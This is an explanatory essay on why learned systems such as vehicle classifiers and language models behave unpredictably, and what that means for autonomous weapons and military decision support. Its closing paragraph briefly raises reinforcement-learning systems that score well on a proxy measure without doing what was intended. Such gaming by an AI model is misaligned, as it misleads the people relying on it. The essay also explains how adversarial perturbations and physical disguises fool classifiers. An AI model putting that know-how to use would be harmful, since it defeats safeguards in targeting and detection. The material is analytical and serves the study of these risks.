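# Why developers cannot fully foresee what machine-learning systems will do, and what follows for decisions to use force

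## What do developers choose, and what does training decide?

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting adjustable numbers to data. A person supplies examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes the numbers until the program does well on that measure. Face recognition, the image recognisers that armed forces use to sort drone video, and the large language models behind chatbots are all made this way. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules that turn an input into an output. Machine learning succeeds at tasks for which nobody knows how to write those rules, but developers cannot fully say what the resulting program will do with an input that nobody has tried.

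That hardly matters when a program sorts holiday photographs, but it matters a good deal when police officers or soldiers rely on a program's output to decide whether to use force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of armed conflict, met with roboticists and computer scientists in 2018 to discuss the problem. According to the resulting ICRC paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the outputs of learned systems are much harder to predict than those of programs with pre-defined instructions, because neither the developer nor the user knows what the system has learned. The following example shows how this happens.

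### Building a vehicle classifier

Suppose a contractor wants a program that takes an aerial photograph of a vehicle and returns the label "military vehicle" or "civilian vehicle". The contractor and the counts below are invented, but the steps are the usual ones.

The developers begin by collecting photographs, say 20,000 of them, and paying people to label each one. They choose the countries, the seasons and the height of the camera, and write the labelling instructions, which must cover cases such as an army's unmarked pickup or a farm lorry full of ammunition. They have much less control over accidental regularities in the pictures. The ICRC gives the example of a recogniser trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which may find cats only when they sit on chairs, or mistake a chair for a cat. Similarly, if most of the army lorries in the collection happen to be driving in convoy, the presence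 of other lorries nearby becomes a useful but unintended clue to the label.

A computer stores a photograph as an array of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, each giving the strength of red, green or blue at one point. A model is a formula that combines these numbers with a second set of numbers, the parameters, to produce a score between 0 and 1, which the developers read as the probability that the vehicle is military. The simplest version would multiply each of the 150,528 numbers by its own parameter and add up the results. For images, developers usually use a neural network, which does something like this in many layers, each feeding its results into the next. It often has many millions of parameters. The developers choose the layers and how they connect, and this determines a vast set of possible rules, one for every setting of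 the parameters. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model's scores are useless for identifying military vehicles.

To get from there to a useful setting, the developers need a number that measures how badly the model is doing. This is the loss, and it serves as the optimisation target, the quantity that training pushes down. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the photograph shows a tank and the model gives "military" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that photograph is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01, a confident mistake, it is 4.6. The training objective is the average over all the training examples:

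L(θ) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Here n is the number of training photographs, x₁ is the first photograph, written as 150,528 numbers, and y₁ is its label, 1 for military and 0 for civilian. All the parameters together are written θ (theta), and f(x₁; θ) is the score the model gives the first photograph with those parameters. The loss on a single photograph is ℓ, and L(θ) is the average loss over all n photographs. Training is a search for a θ that makes L(θ) small.

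The formula contains no terms for tracks, turrets or the law of war. It penalises calling an ambulance "military" exactly as much as calling a tank "civilian" with equal confidence. The developers can change that, for instance by counting every civilian vehicle ten times. Such a change has real effects, but it alters the score that guides the search and does not specify how to recognise an ambulance.

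The search itself usually runs by gradient descent. For every parameter, calculus gives a slope: how fast the average loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The procedure then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

The symbol ∇L is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and η (eta) is the size of the step. In practice, the computer estimates the slopes from a small random batch of photographs, takes a step, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. The developers choose the step size, the batch size and when to stop, though the ICRC points out that it is hard to know when a model is good enough. Training sets the parameters, and there are millions of them, so nobody looks at most of their values.

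The ICRC compares reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, to a drop of water landing on top of a mountain of unknown shape. The drop will predictably end up in the lake below, but nobody can predict its route. The comparison also suits gradient descent, except that there are many lakes. Different starting values can lead to different parameters with about the same loss. This is called underspecification, and it becomes important when such systems meet unfamiliar conditions.

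Finally, the developers measure the error. Before training, they set aside 2,000 of the photographs, the held-out data, and trained the model only on the other 18,000. A model with millions of parameters can come close to memorising its training examples, so a low loss on them can be poor evidence of how it will perform on others. The developers use the held-out photographs to estimate generalisation, the behaviour of the trained system on inputs it was not trained on. If the classifier gets 60 of the 2,000 wrong, its error rate is 3 per cent, which is a fair estimate for further photographs of the same sort. The developers cannot test every possible image of this size, because the number of them has more than 362,000 digits. Most would be meaningless speckle, but even the sensible ones are far too many to try.

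Most developers then freeze the parameters. The ICRC notes that in most civilian applications training stops before use, because mixing training and use leads to more errors. If training continues during use, the people who supply the new data also shape the rule. In 2016, for example, users of a Microsoft chatbot quickly got it to produce extremist remarks.

Developers train language models by the same procedure on a much larger scale. The input is a stretch of text, the "label" is the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that followed. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and on rewards. Unlike a vehicle classifier, which can err only by choosing the wrong one of two labels, a language model can produce almost any text. In *AI International Security Understanding Risks Paving the Path for Confidence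 Building Measures* (2023), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) describes language models as better at generalising than many other systems and, for that reason, as needing additional safety tests.

### A rule that nobody wrote

A rule written by hand is easier to predict than the classifier. According to the ICRC, many air defence systems fire when an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and on a certain trajectory. The engineer who wrote that rule can say, without running the system, what it will do about an object just above that speed range. Someone could also write a rule for vehicles: "if it runs on tracks, it is military." The wording shows that a bulldozer will count as military and a wheeled armoured car will not. The author can quickly list these faults and decide which to fix.

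Nobody knows how to write the part of the rule that finds tracks among 150,528 numbers. A radar measures speed more or less directly, but tracks look different from every angle and in every light. Developers turned to training because it avoids this difficulty, but it leaves them without a written version of that part of the rule.

In a sense a trained classifier is also an exact rule, and anyone with access can print out its parameters. But the printout is a list of millions of numbers, with no separate entry for tracks or turrets, and its developers cannot find its faults by reading it. In 2019 the ICRC said that efforts to look inside such "black boxes" were at an early stage. In 2025 *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* still found that typically no formal theory guarantees how a modern network behaves, and that a small change in the input may change the output chaotically.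 An engineer who has tested the hand-written air defence rule at two speeds inside the permitted range can be confident about the speeds in between. Because a classifier can be so sensitive to small changes, its correct label on one photograph of a lorry is weaker evidence that it will label the next photograph of the same lorry correctly.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who discuss military AI agree that predictability matters but often mean different things by it, so Holland Michel (2020) began *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, by asking what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. A system can be unpredictable in at least three ways. It may perform well in one week or place and badly in another. It may perform consistently overall while nobody can anticipate its individual actions, such as how it will label a particular lorry. Or people may be unable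 to anticipate the effects of using it, which depend on who is standing near the lorry and what happens after the label appears.

The ICRC defines the terms slightly differently. It calls consistency "reliability", a measure of how often a system fails, and uses "predictability" for knowledge of what will happen in a given circumstance. Within predictability, it separates knowing how a system works from knowing the outcome of using it. Its best example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine can be very reliable, going off every time something heavy enough steps on it, and its workings are well understood. Yet the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. Some loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until they detect a target, pose the same problem. Such a weapon may reliably attack only one type of radar signal, but the person who launches it does not know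 which radar it will hit or whether there are civilians beside it.

The mine also disposes of a common confusion. Writers on this subject often contrast learned systems with "deterministic" software, as both the ICRC and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* do. But a classifier with frozen parameters is normally deterministic as well. Run it twice on the same photograph and, small quirks of hardware aside, the same score comes out. Determinism means that the input fixes the output. For a person to foresee the output, that person must also know the input in advance and have some way of working out the result. The soldier with the mine can work out the result and lacks the input. The user of the vehicle classifier lacks the input too, because tomorrow's photographs do not exist yet, and in addition has no general way to learn what the classifier will make of a photograph short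 of running it. (Language models commonly add a random draw when they pick each word, so that the same question can bring different answers. Switching the draw off makes the answers more repeatable. It does not tell anyone what they will be.)

Unpredictable behaviour does not have to be a malfunction. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. They argue that even if the designers made no errors, a system could still produce results that are formally correct, unwanted, and impossible to foresee when it went into use. For example, the classifier might correctly label a column of army vehicles "military" when the column is carrying wounded soldiers to hospital, a case that the person who switched the system on might never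 have considered.

The 3 per cent error rate is an average, and the rate for some kinds of vehicle can be much higher. If 50 of the 2,000 held-out photographs show a civilian lorry with a tarpaulin over its load, and 40 of the 60 mistakes are among those 50, then the classifier is wrong about covered lorries 80 per cent of the time and about everything else roughly 1 per cent of the time. On a road where every fifth vehicle is a covered lorry, the same classifier with the same parameters would get about 17 per cent of the traffic wrong. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use.

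The developers could find this out by sorting the held-out photographs into lorries with and without tarpaulins and counting the errors in each group, but only if they thought to check for tarpaulins. Errors can just as easily be concentrated in photographs with a certain angle of shadow, or with some combination of colour and background that has no name. Even a complete table of error rates for every group would give only the probability of an error on the next lorry.

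### The objection that much is predictable

It would be wrong to conclude that learned systems are unpredictable through and through. The held-out error rate is itself a prediction, and usually a good one so long as the new photographs resemble the old. Developers of large models can do something more striking. They can forecast the average loss of a model they have not yet built, from a series of smaller ones, by means of regularities known as scaling laws. A common form is:

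L(N) ≈ L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. If there is enough training data, each doubling of the model's size removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. Companies use such curves to plan very expensive training runs. A field that can do this has some understanding of its product. The ICRC says of reinforcement learning that the way a system will learn and then perform is "entirely unpredictable", which is too sweeping if it is taken to cover averages.

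Scaling laws forecast a model's average loss on text or images like those used in training. An insurer can forecast next year's deaths among a million customers quite closely without knowing which customers will die. Similarly, a lower loss means that a language model gives higher probabilities to the right words overall, but the model may not handle a particular request better. The scaling curve does not predict what the model will write when an officer asks whether a building is a lawful target. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators of a system's validity, so a claim that a system is predictable needs to specify the indicator. The paper also describes a trade-off between validity and predictability. A buyer might reasonably prefer a classifier with 5 per cent error and well-understood weak spots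 to one with 3 per cent error and unknown ones.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, calls the models' outputs inherently unpredictable and adds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Both claims can be true, because evaluation shows how often a model gives a certain kind of bad answer but not which conversation will produce the next one. In a 2021 UNIDIR report on data problems in autonomous systems, Holland Michel called the ways in which such systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is about right for individual failures, but a commander can foresee that failures will occur, and often their approximate rate, well enough to plan for them.

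Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that a system's predictability varies with its surroundings and with how well its users understand it, and that it cannot be measured in the same way everywhere. A developer therefore cannot measure the vehicle classifier's predictability once, at the factory, and expect the figure to hold in every army and every war.

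### Autonomous weapons and decision support

So far the classifier has only produced labels. Whether a label leads to harm depends on what people connect it to.

They might connect it to a loitering munition that dives on any vehicle with a "military" score above 0.95. That would be an autonomous weapon system, which the ICRC defines as a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who launches it has chosen an area and a type of target, but does not know which vehicle it will strike, or when, or exactly where. States have not agreed on a single definition. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most cited one comes from the 2023 version of a United States Department of Defense directive, where the test is whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree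 and does not require machine learning. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 existing weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition. Weapons of that generation generally ran on simple hand-written rules, and there was already uncertainty about what they would encounter. Replacing those rules with a learned classifier adds uncertainty about how the weapon will classify what it detects. A legal review of the weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I would have to address both. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) identifies the danger as mistaken attacks that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

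Or the contractor might send the same labels to an analyst's screen. The program is then a decision-support system: it recommends or ranks, and a person formally decides. Another 50 systems in the Stockholm survey worked this way, using automatic target recognition to advise a human operator. The analyst can reject a label that looks wrong, which is a real safeguard, but the contractor's customer has still handed part of the work to the program. If a day's imagery contains 5,000 vehicles and the classifier marks 100, the analyst probably studies only the 100. A covered lorry among them is already labelled "military" when the analyst first sees it, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is called automation bias. Partly for this reason, the ICRC extended its concern about unpredictability and bias to decision support. According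 to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), discussions between governments dealt only with autonomous weapons until a United Nations General Assembly resolution of December 2024 widened them to other military uses, including intelligence and command.

In both arrangements, people delegate part of a decision to use force. With the munition, they delegate the choice of which vehicle to strike and when. With the screen, they delegate the search and some of the judgement about its results. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* objects to saying that the machine "decides" in either case, because machines are not agents. Spazian and colleagues observe that people choose to give systems more autonomy; it does not follow automatically from greater capability. The ICRC warned in 2019 that a software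 upgrade alone might turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one, and the classifier inside could stay the same.

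## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in new situations?

The contractor's classifier will have passed its held-out test with 3 per cent error before it reaches a munition or an analyst's screen. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, with the same countries, seasons and camera height. A classifier that scores well in those conditions can do much worse in others, partly because many different rules can produce the same test score.

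### Equal scores, different models

Suppose the contractor trains the classifier twice on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate the starting parameters and the order of the batches. Both versions get 3 per cent of the held-out photographs wrong, and most buyers would treat them as the same product.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether such twins behave alike. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image recogniser, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, changing only the seed. They did something similar with 30 copies of BiT, a bigger model that had first trained on some 300 million other images. They then ran stress tests on heavily distorted versions of the ordinary test images and on ObjectNet, a collection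 that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
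| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores on pixelated images were spread about 24 times as widely. If the pixelated-image scores follow a bell curve, roughly one copy in six got less than 17.3 per cent right and one in six got more than 22.1 per cent. Scores on ordinary images were little help in identifying the copies that did better on distorted images, because the correlation between the two was too weak to distinguish from zero.

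Averages also don't show how often the copies disagreed. Two equally good ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of the unusual images in ObjectNet. When they disagreed, the answer a user got depended on which copy they had.

D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, and distinguish it from the more familiar problem of training data that don't suit the task. If unsuitable data were the only cause, models trained the same way would have the same defects. In their experiments, the defects varied with the random seed, a number that developers choose arbitrarily.

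The team found the same pattern in medicine. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random start of the final training stage. Accuracy varied more between versions on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The sample from the new camera was small, 287 images against 3,712, but a statistical test suggested that this did not explain the difference. For the vehicle classifier, a new camera on the drone would be a comparable change, and so would a routine software update. If the contractor retrains the model and gets 3 per cent again, the earlier trials in dust or snow still tested a different model.

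Still, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. The ResNet-50 copies differed from one another by a few points on pixelated images, but they lost 56 points on average. They must have shared something that worked on clean photographs and stopped working on pixelated ones.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In its simplest example, the researchers trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to sort the pictures by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to the level of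 guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

At least three rules fit the training pictures. A system could classify the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score perfectly on a held-out test from the same collection. To rule out pixel counting, someone must first suspect that size might matter and then make pictures in which the sizes vary.

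Real photographs contain such coincidences without anyone planting them. Cows usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe recognisers that identify cows well until the cow is on a beach. Another network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It was identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scans, and using how common pneumonia was there to make its prediction. A network trained on the vehicle collection could similarly use convoys to identify army vehicles, and would then label a convoy of food aid as military.

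A shortcut sometimes scores better than the intended rule on the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer recogniser that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions that worried them. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have been based on information missing from the photograph. A developer who picks the model with the lowest held-out error will therefore pick one that uses the ink, and it will do worse on patients no doctor has examined.

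More data does not necessarily solve this. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts, because many of the coincidences are real features of the world. For example, ten million more pictures of cows would still mostly show cows on grass. The design of the model can rule out some shortcuts. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, would not have sorted stars from moons by position. But designers can exclude only the shortcuts that someone has thought of, and Geirhos and colleagues note that some depend on fine patterns almost invisible to people.

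### How much worse can the error get?

The earlier example of a road with many covered lorries was a mild case of distribution shift, because the vehicles were familiar and only their proportions were new. Anyone who knew those proportions and the error rate for each kind of vehicle could work out the overall error rate. Predicting how the system will perform is much harder when the pictures themselves are unfamiliar.

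There is a well-known theorem about this, from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers with two possible labels, such as "military" and "civilian". Leaving aside a correction for limited samples, it reads:

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

Here h is the trained classifier, ε_old(h) is its error rate in the setting where it was trained and tested, and ε_new(h) is its error rate in the setting where it is used. The quantity d measures how different the two settings are for this kind of model. Any two rules the model could have learned disagree at some rate in the old setting and at some rate in the new one, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. Finally, λ (lambda) is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any one of these rules can achieve.

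The proof compares h with h*, the best joint rule. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the new setting than in the old one, by the definition of d. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these steps gives the bound.

Suppose ½ d is 12 percentage points and λ is 5. The classifier with 3 per cent error in testing then has at most 20 per cent error in the new country, and possibly far less. The contractor knows only the test error, so it cannot calculate this limit.

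The contractor needs photographs from the new setting to estimate d, but unlabelled ones are enough. Ben-David and colleagues show that the contractor can measure a closely related quantity by training a second classifier to tell old photographs from new ones. If this second classifier does little better than chance, the settings are similar as far as that kind of classifier can detect. An army might take some of the new photographs on peacetime flights, but it cannot photograph a war's burnt-out streets, improvised armour or refugee columns before the war starts.

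λ is worse, because it depends on error in the new setting and so requires correct labels from there. Ben-David and colleagues simply assume that some rule works well in both places. That is reasonable for cows. It may fail if the white pickups that belonged to farmers in the training country belong to a militia in the new one. The same picture then has two different correct labels, no rule that sees only the picture can get both right, and λ is large.

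Even when photographs are available, the full theorem is of little practical use for modern networks. Its correction for limited samples grows with the model's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns of labels the model can produce. With a capacity of one million and 10,000 photographs from each setting, the correction is about 178. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound this large guarantees nothing.

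D'Amour's experiment gives a more concrete idea of the size of d. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary images of the kinds of objects found in ObjectNet, and on 50.9 per cent of the images in ObjectNet itself. If we extend the definition of d from two labels to many, half of d is at least the difference between these rates, about 26 percentage points. Both sets of photographs showed the same kinds of household objects, in places where a person would have little trouble recognising them.

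The same problem arises with text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into a part that developers can observe and a part they cannot, and point out that established corrections deal only with the observable part. For instance, a developer can see that intelligence reports from a new region are shorter, but may have no record of how carefully their writers checked them. The paper's method turns an assumption about the strength of such hidden factors into a bound on the worst performance, and it improved results in experiments. However, its way of inferring that strength from data requires labelled examples from the new setting.

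Testing can make a system less reliable in new situations if developers keep adjusting it until it does well at one test site. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on data from many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning for Europe may make the weapon less accurate in the tropics, even though its training data included the tropics. The statistical reasoning is sound, because each adjustment favours whatever helps at the test site.

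In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a real failure of this kind in an experimental target recogniser, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The system first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the system was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

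The evidence for these numbers is thin, because they come from one officer's spoken remarks and Defense One cites no test report. It is unclear how many images the test used or what counted as a correct answer, so 25 per cent could have been better or worse than guessing. Military Times, crediting Defense One, wrote that the accuracy was for "real conditions", although the original article was about a test. Still, the failure is unsurprising. Missiles look very different from above, and according to the article, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are hard to get. The system's high confidence is more worrying than its low accuracy, since an operator who saw a score of 90 per cent would have had no warning that the system was likely to be wrong.

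### When an opponent chooses the input

Unlike snow or dust, an enemy tries to defeat a classifier. An adversarial example is an input designed to produce a wrong answer. Some are pictures altered so subtly that a person sees no difference from the original.

This can happen in the simplest version of the vehicle model, a weighted sum of the photograph's 150,528 numbers. Suppose those numbers run from 0 to 1 and each parameter is about 0.01 in size, positive or negative. Suppose also that the total for a picture of a tank is 3, which the usual formula converts into a 95 per cent probability of "military". An opponent who knows the parameters changes every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.00004, but together they lower it by 5.9, to −2.9, and the probability of "military"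 falls to 5 per cent.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.015, so a classifier can pass every test with grainy or noisy pictures and still be vulnerable to a deliberate change that is no larger. Much the same method works on real networks, which have many layers. Calculus gives a slope for every number in the image, just as it does for every parameter, so an opponent can use the training procedure's arithmetic to adjust the picture instead of the model.

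An enemy usually cannot edit the image inside a drone, but he can paint a vehicle or attach a printed patch to it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compared the effect of such patches on older object detectors and on newer vision-language models, which find an object from a description in words. The newer models could be as vulnerable as the older ones, or more so. One of them, InternVL3-2B, failed 57.7 per cent of the time on images similar to those for which the patches had been made, nearly always by reporting no object. On street scenes from a different source, it failed 35.4 per cent of the time, but missed objects accounted for only 4.6 points of that. In the rest, the model marked the wrong place or the wrong thing, which later software cannot detect. In a weapon, these errors are much more dangerous than missed objects, because the weapon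 may locate a tank where a bus is standing.

Opponents may be able to fool a system without any mathematics. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes an experiment by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Task & Purpose's summary, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot so that its developers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

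This story also has a single source, Phil Root of DARPA, who told it to Scharre, and the published accounts give no technical details. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, so the story is not good evidence that today's detectors miss people in boxes. It is useful because it shows that the Marines could fool the detector with a day to experiment and no knowledge of its parameters. Root remembered hearing the two under the box giggling the whole way, which a human sentry would probably have noticed.

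In the terms of Ben-David's bound, the opponent chooses the new setting after the developers have fixed the classifier, and looks for one where the classifier does badly. If the developers add cardboard boxes to the training data, the opponent can try something else. Because both sides keep adapting, shift is normal in war, whereas in civilian uses such as sorting parcels, most days resemble the last.

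Armies have long deceived human lookouts with camouflage, dummy tanks and false radio traffic. A learned system is not necessarily easier to deceive overall, and it does not get tired. But sentries differ from one another and can change their minds during a watch. If a thousand munitions carry the same frozen classifier, a disguise that works against one will probably work against them all until someone notices and retrains the classifier.

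### Language models in a simulated crisis

For a language model, a new situation may be just the same question in different words. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 in a wargame about a confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Each model had to recommend, in its own words, what the American president should do. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times for each model.

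The researchers scored each pair by using another language model to compare the meanings of the two texts. Scores run from 0, for identical texts, to 1, for roughly unrelated ones. To calibrate the method, they altered ordinary answers in known ways. Swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in content.

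All five models gave answers that varied more than rewording alone would explain. In one pair from GPT-4, which scored 0.73 for inconsistency, both answers recommended talks through the United Nations. One also advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops. The other advised spending $200 million on automated defences for the naval task force and authorising crews to use non-lethal means, such as flares, against the other side's maritime militia. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models.

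Some of this variation comes from randomness in how language models pick their words, so the researchers reduced that randomness. Even at a low setting, the answers differed more than texts with the same meaning should. The researchers then turned the randomness off for the four OpenAI models and gave each one 20 versions of the prompt that meant the same thing. The answers became more consistent, but still differed more than expected for texts with the same meaning. For most models, rewording the prompt had about as much effect as the low level of randomness. An officer might therefore get different advice after rephrasing a sentence, even with the randomness off.

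Different advice is not necessarily bad advice. Two experienced diplomats might disagree as much as the two GPT-4 answers did, and the study did not include human advisers for comparison. Answers became more consistent after one of the player nation's ships misfired and caused casualties, perhaps because there were fewer sensible responses. The study used only one kind of crisis, four of its five models came from one company, and none had extra training for military use. But the result undermines the common practice of checking such a system by asking each question once and approving the answer.

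### Have larger models narrowed the gap?

Larger models have narrowed the gap between performance on ordinary tests and in new situations in some cases, but by less than their progress on ordinary tests would suggest. In D'Amour's study, pixelating the images lowered the accuracy of the larger BiT models by 31 points, compared with 56 for ResNet-50. But on images with altered contrast, the BiT copies differed from one another more than twice as much as the ResNet-50 copies.

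Since then, according to *LAION-C* (2025), the older tests of distribution shift have become less challenging for vision models trained on enormous collections of images from the web. One reason may be that these collections already contain many blurred and snowy pictures, so the tests show the models nothing new. *LAION-C* therefore describes the models' ability to generalise as underexplored. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which strengthens each change step by step, found that larger models were more robust, but in part because they were more accurate to begin with. The best model under a mild change was sometimes not the best under a strong one. Accuracy declined gradually as snow increased, whereas most failures under a change to cartoon style came at about the same strength. Testing a model in light snow could therefore help predict how it will perform in heavy snow, but testing it under a slight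 change of style might not reveal that it will fail under a stronger one.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that changing the training method helped more than making models larger. Larger versions of ordinary classifiers did no better on birds against misleading backgrounds or on tissue samples from unfamiliar hospitals. On satellite images, the first increase in size helped but further increases did not. An ordinary classifier needs only some feature that separates the labels, so it can learn to identify cows by the grass around them. A generative classifier models what the pictures in each category look like as a whole, which made it less dependent on such shortcuts.

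Results also vary between families of models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that larger CLIP models were generally less robust to everyday image changes than smaller ones, while larger DINO v2 models were more robust than smaller ones. Between the two families, DINO v2 was more robust to image compression and CLIP to blur. A buyer would therefore have to test the specific model on the kind of image change expected.

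Some theory suggests that larger language models can tolerate more shift. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyses a simplified, linear model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. The amount of shift this model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so four times the capacity allows twice the shift. Tests on 21 real models showed a broadly similar trend, but the mathematical result covers only the simplified model.

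In experiments, larger models are not always more robust than smaller ones. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) took school mathematics problems that models could normally solve and tested how many they still got right when pushed away from the wording they would otherwise have produced. Among the basic versions of the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest still solved 6 per cent under the mildest interference and the one with 32 billion parameters solved 59 per cent, but the largest, with 72 billion, solved only 39 per cent. Further training to follow instructions helped a great deal, raising the 32-billion version to 93 per cent. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) gave models the same text cut into unusual pieces. On mathematics problems in several languages, a model with 4 billion parameters lost 21 per cent of its performance and one with 14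 billion lost 16 per cent. Across all the tests, most of the improvement came with the first increase in size.

*Caliper* (2026) found no such improvement. It measured how much accuracy models lost on questions about cause and effect when the vocabulary changed but the causal structure did not. Going from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters did not close the gap. The 2025 and 2026 models in the comparison lost between 5.0 and 9.8 points, much like the 2024 models. A headline score on the original questions would not reveal this loss. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

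The most direct evidence on dependability comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which examined AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while capability improved much faster. Larger models were generally more robust to disturbances, but often less consistent from one attempt to the next. If an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.97 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is 33 per cent. Developers can report either figure. A programmer who can discard four bad drafts may care mostly about the higher one, but a soldier who acts on each recommendation as it arrives depends on the lower one.

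## Why does choosing an optimisation target not settle behaviour?

The vehicle classifier had a fairly straightforward target. People labelled the photographs, and a low loss meant that the model mostly agreed with them. Many tasks have no such labels. Nobody can mark every small movement of a robot arm as right or wrong, so developers use reinforcement learning and reward the system for results. They have to turn what they want into something a computer can measure, and the system may score well on that measure without doing what they wanted.

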